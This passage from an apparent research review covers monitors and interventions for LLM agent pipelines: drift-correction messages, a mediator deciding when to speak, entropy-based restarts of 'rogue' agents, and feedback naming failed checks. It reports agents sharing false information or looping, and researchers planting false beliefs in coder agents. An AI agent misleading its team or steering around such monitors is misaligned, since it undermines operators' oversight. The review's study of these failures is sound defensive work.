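Suppose the intervention rescues 45% of failing runs, the best recovery rate in Dubey's repair experiments. With selective deferral and a 2% base rate, only 5% of alarms are correct, so the intervention must ruin fewer than 2.4% of the healthy runs it reaches to save more runs than it ruins. With AgentForesight's estimated precision of 40%, the limit is 30%. Logging or a mild reminder may therefore be all that an operator can safely automate with a Reddit-quality forecaster. This calculation leaves out the resources the intervention uses.

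### What to write and when to send it

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared corrective messages and times to send them. In 1,200 conversations, a language model played a student with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who was telling a friend about school. Models often drift out of such roles. Every four turns, four LLM judges scored how strongly the symptoms showed, from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns.

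Some conversations received a message at three fixed points, while others received one only when the rating had moved at least about 4.3 points from its first value. The table shows how much each approach slowed the decline compared with no intervention.

| Message | Fixed schedule | After detected drift |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder to stay in character | 22% | 27% |
| Full description of the character | 35% | 38% |
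| Instruction about the specific behaviors that had changed | Not tested | 87% |

Waiting to detect drift before sending a message made no significant difference overall. It also led to more messages, with a median of four or five per conversation for the two standard messages, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

The specific instructions worked much better, but the 87% probably overstates their advantage. The model that wrote them received the judges' ratings for each symptom, and the same judges scored the results, so the instructions targeted exactly what the study measured. The study also had no version that gave the instructions on a fixed schedule, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from detecting drift. Still, the result suggests that a monitor's diagnosis of the problem may matter more than when it raises the alarm.

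Timing would matter more in a pipeline that rarely fails. Most of the role-playing conversations drifted, so a scheduled reminder was usually needed. If only 2% of runs fail, the other 98% don't need a scheduled message. Intervening in them anyway may be acceptable for a short reminder but not for a restart. Instructions given at the start, like those that reduced Sun and colleagues' collaboration tax, avoid the timing problem.

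### When should a mediator speak?

A mediator can join the conversation to help the group continue, as DRIFTPolicy's adviser does for debating agents. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of people. It looks for eight kinds of breakdown, including conflicts, forgotten constraints and discussions going in circles. If it finds one that needs help, it selects instructions for that problem and writes a short message to the group. It should stay silent if the participants are already sorting out the problem.

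The researchers tested ProACT at 3,244 points in conversations, mostly from GitHub discussions and meetings. Language models labeled each point as a time to speak or to stay silent, with humans reviewing unclear cases, and the labels were split evenly. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, ProACT spoke at 39% of the points labeled for silence. An ordinary chat prompt produced a reply at all of them.

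The published figures imply that ProACT spoke at about 72% of the points where it should have. Its error rates are therefore similar to those of the Reddit forecasters, even though it only had to recognize a current problem. An LLM judge accepted most of its silences, but it also accepted 65% of the ordinary model's replies at points labeled for silence, so either the judge was lenient or the labels were debatable.

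The judge rated ProACT's messages 3.99 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.49 for ordinary replies. The improvement was 1.33 points in committee and governance discussions but only 0.38 in programming, where participants often already post explicit questions and error messages. Yang and colleagues tested isolated moments in recorded conversations, so they could not measure whether a message helped the group.

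In the date-parsing log, a mediator could ask the reviewer for one failing row. The coder had already asked for this in message 4, so the mediator would only need to notice that nobody had answered and repeat the request, which requires no knowledge of dates.

### Restarting the conversation

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) tested restarts in a detective game. One agent knows what the culprit looks like, and another has descriptions of ten suspects. They exchange questions and answers until the first agent accuses someone or they run out of turns. A premature accusation can lose the game for both.

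The monitor measures how uncertain an agent's language model is when it names a suspect. If the model gives each possible next token a probability $p_i$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain, about 0.20 when it favors one of two suspects by 95% to 5%, and 0.69 when it is evenly split between them. A small classifier can combine entropy with two other measures of the distribution's shape and the turn number to estimate the chance of success. If the estimate is too low, the game restarts. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 72B.

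| Method | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.8% | 23.9 |
| Up to one restart per agent | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| Up to two restarts per agent | 72.2% | 42.5 |
| Restarts triggered by the weakest monitor | 62.0% | 30.6 |
| Resetting only the flagged agent's step | 56.6% | 20.1 |

The weakest monitor barely improved the results, though it used nearly as many turns as the best monitor with one restart. Restarting a game that was going well gives it another chance to fail, so the monitor has to pick the right games to restart. Resetting only one agent's step did not help, perhaps because any false information stayed in the conversation.

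Barbi and colleagues report gains of up to 17.4% in the detective game, 2.5% in code generation and 20% in a game where agents share a stock of fish. The 17.4% comes from a harder version of the detective game with 14 suspects and two restarts. In the fishing game, the stock survived in 55% of 20 games, up from 35%, but that is a difference of only four games and could easily be chance. Code generation is the closest of the three to ordinary pipeline work, and it had the smallest gain.

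The researchers also reviewed 50 alarms from the detective game. In 48%, an agent had shared false information, and in 16% it kept asking about the same suspect. Another 12% involved agents that lost track of their role or forgot what they had learned. The researchers found no specific problem in the remaining 24%, which may have been false alarms. These alarms only added turns, because nothing outside the game had changed, unlike in Zheng and colleagues' laptop purchase example.

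A restart also has to go back far enough to remove the error. In the date-parsing log, returning to message 5 would leave the faulty function in place. Returning to message 1 would remove it, but the coder might make the same assumption again.

### Telling an agent which check failed

Dubey reduced the risk of repeating the mistake by combining a restart with a message. After a failed check, the system returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and let it continue with new instructions. The experiments used single agents that looked up information and calculated totals. The table shows how many of 55 wrong runs each approach fixed, averaged over three attempts.

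| What the agent received | Runs fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| A request to check its work | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| The check's findings, including figures | 36% |
| An additional instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

The 16% is the rate at which a second attempt succeeds by luck. Naming the failed check was the only feedback that did clearly better than this after a correction for the number of comparisons. Agents given the figures did no better than agents told only which check had failed, even though the figures included the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases.

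Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It broke no correct runs because the checks flagged none of them. A monitor with a typical Reddit forecaster's false positive rate would have sent about a third of the correct runs back for repair.

A similar message in the date-parsing log would state that the function fails on the planner's sample row but would not include the right date format. The coder would then have a reason to look at the row again.

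Repair doesn't work for every failure. In a smaller live test with five kinds of planted fault, retrying fixed four of the five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but none of the runs with other faults. When a tool is broken, a second attempt gets the same bad result. Stopping a run can still save resources, since looping agents ended after 10 steps instead of 30. An operator could start by sending a message about the failed check, and call a person if the next attempt fails it too.

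### Could intervention silence useful disagreement?

Chang and colleagues warn that a tool like ConvoWizard could discourage people from disagreeing at all. A monitor that calmed every argument among agents might cause more of the premature consensus that Pitre and colleagues found in failed debates.

Some researchers deliberately add disagreement. *Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) introduces a "catfish agent" that challenges early agreement among agents making medical diagnoses. According to the paper, overly assertive dissent can derail a discussion or obscure important evidence.

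*When Disagreements Elicit Robustness* (Ju, Wang et al., 2025), originally titled *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how disagreement affects programming teams. Each team had a manager, three coders and an agent that ran the code. In one experiment, the researchers switched two of the coders to other language models, which presumably have somewhat different knowledge. Teams based on Llama and InternLM then solved more problems, while teams based on Qwen, the strongest of the three models, did slightly worse.

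Ju and colleagues attribute the gains to conflicting knowledge, which they say leads agents to consider more solutions. But the models also differ in ability. Qwen teams solved 71% of the problems on their own, Llama teams 31% and InternLM teams 5%. Adding a Qwen coder could therefore help a weaker team even if the agents never disagreed.

The second experiment gave one coder a false belief about something the task required, such as that Python removes duplicates with a function called "distinct" instead of "set". This hardly changed the results. Llama teams solved between 29% and 31% of the problems, and Qwen teams between 71% and 72%, depending on how the researchers had planted the belief. The teams often solved the problem without using the disputed function. However, performance collapsed when the researchers planted too many false beliefs.

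An alarm at the first sign of a factual dispute would have interrupted many teams that could work around the dispute. Some teams could not recover, however, so leaving every dispute alone would also be a mistake.

One solution is to base alarms on lost progress instead of dissent. ProACT counts a disagreement as a breakdown only if it blocks the group's work, for example by hiding a trade-off or repeating an unresolved issue. A monitor could let agents argue as long as they keep adding evidence or improving the work, and raise an alarm when the same objection returns and the result still fails the same check. In the date-parsing log, the monitor would raise the alarm because of the failing sample row, not the reviewer's four rejections.

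This rule also has a weakness, because a lack of progress is sometimes the right outcome. A reviewer that keeps blocking an unsafe release would look much like a reviewer that is stalling a good release. The intervention should therefore ask for the missing evidence, not for agreement. For example, asking "Which row fails?" would help the coder without pressuring the reviewer to approve the code.

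Researchers could test this by giving one agent in each team a correct minority view and measuring how often the agent keeps it, with and without the intervention. If a monitor reduces stalled runs but these agents abandon the correct view more often, some of the apparent improvement is faster agreement on wrong answers.
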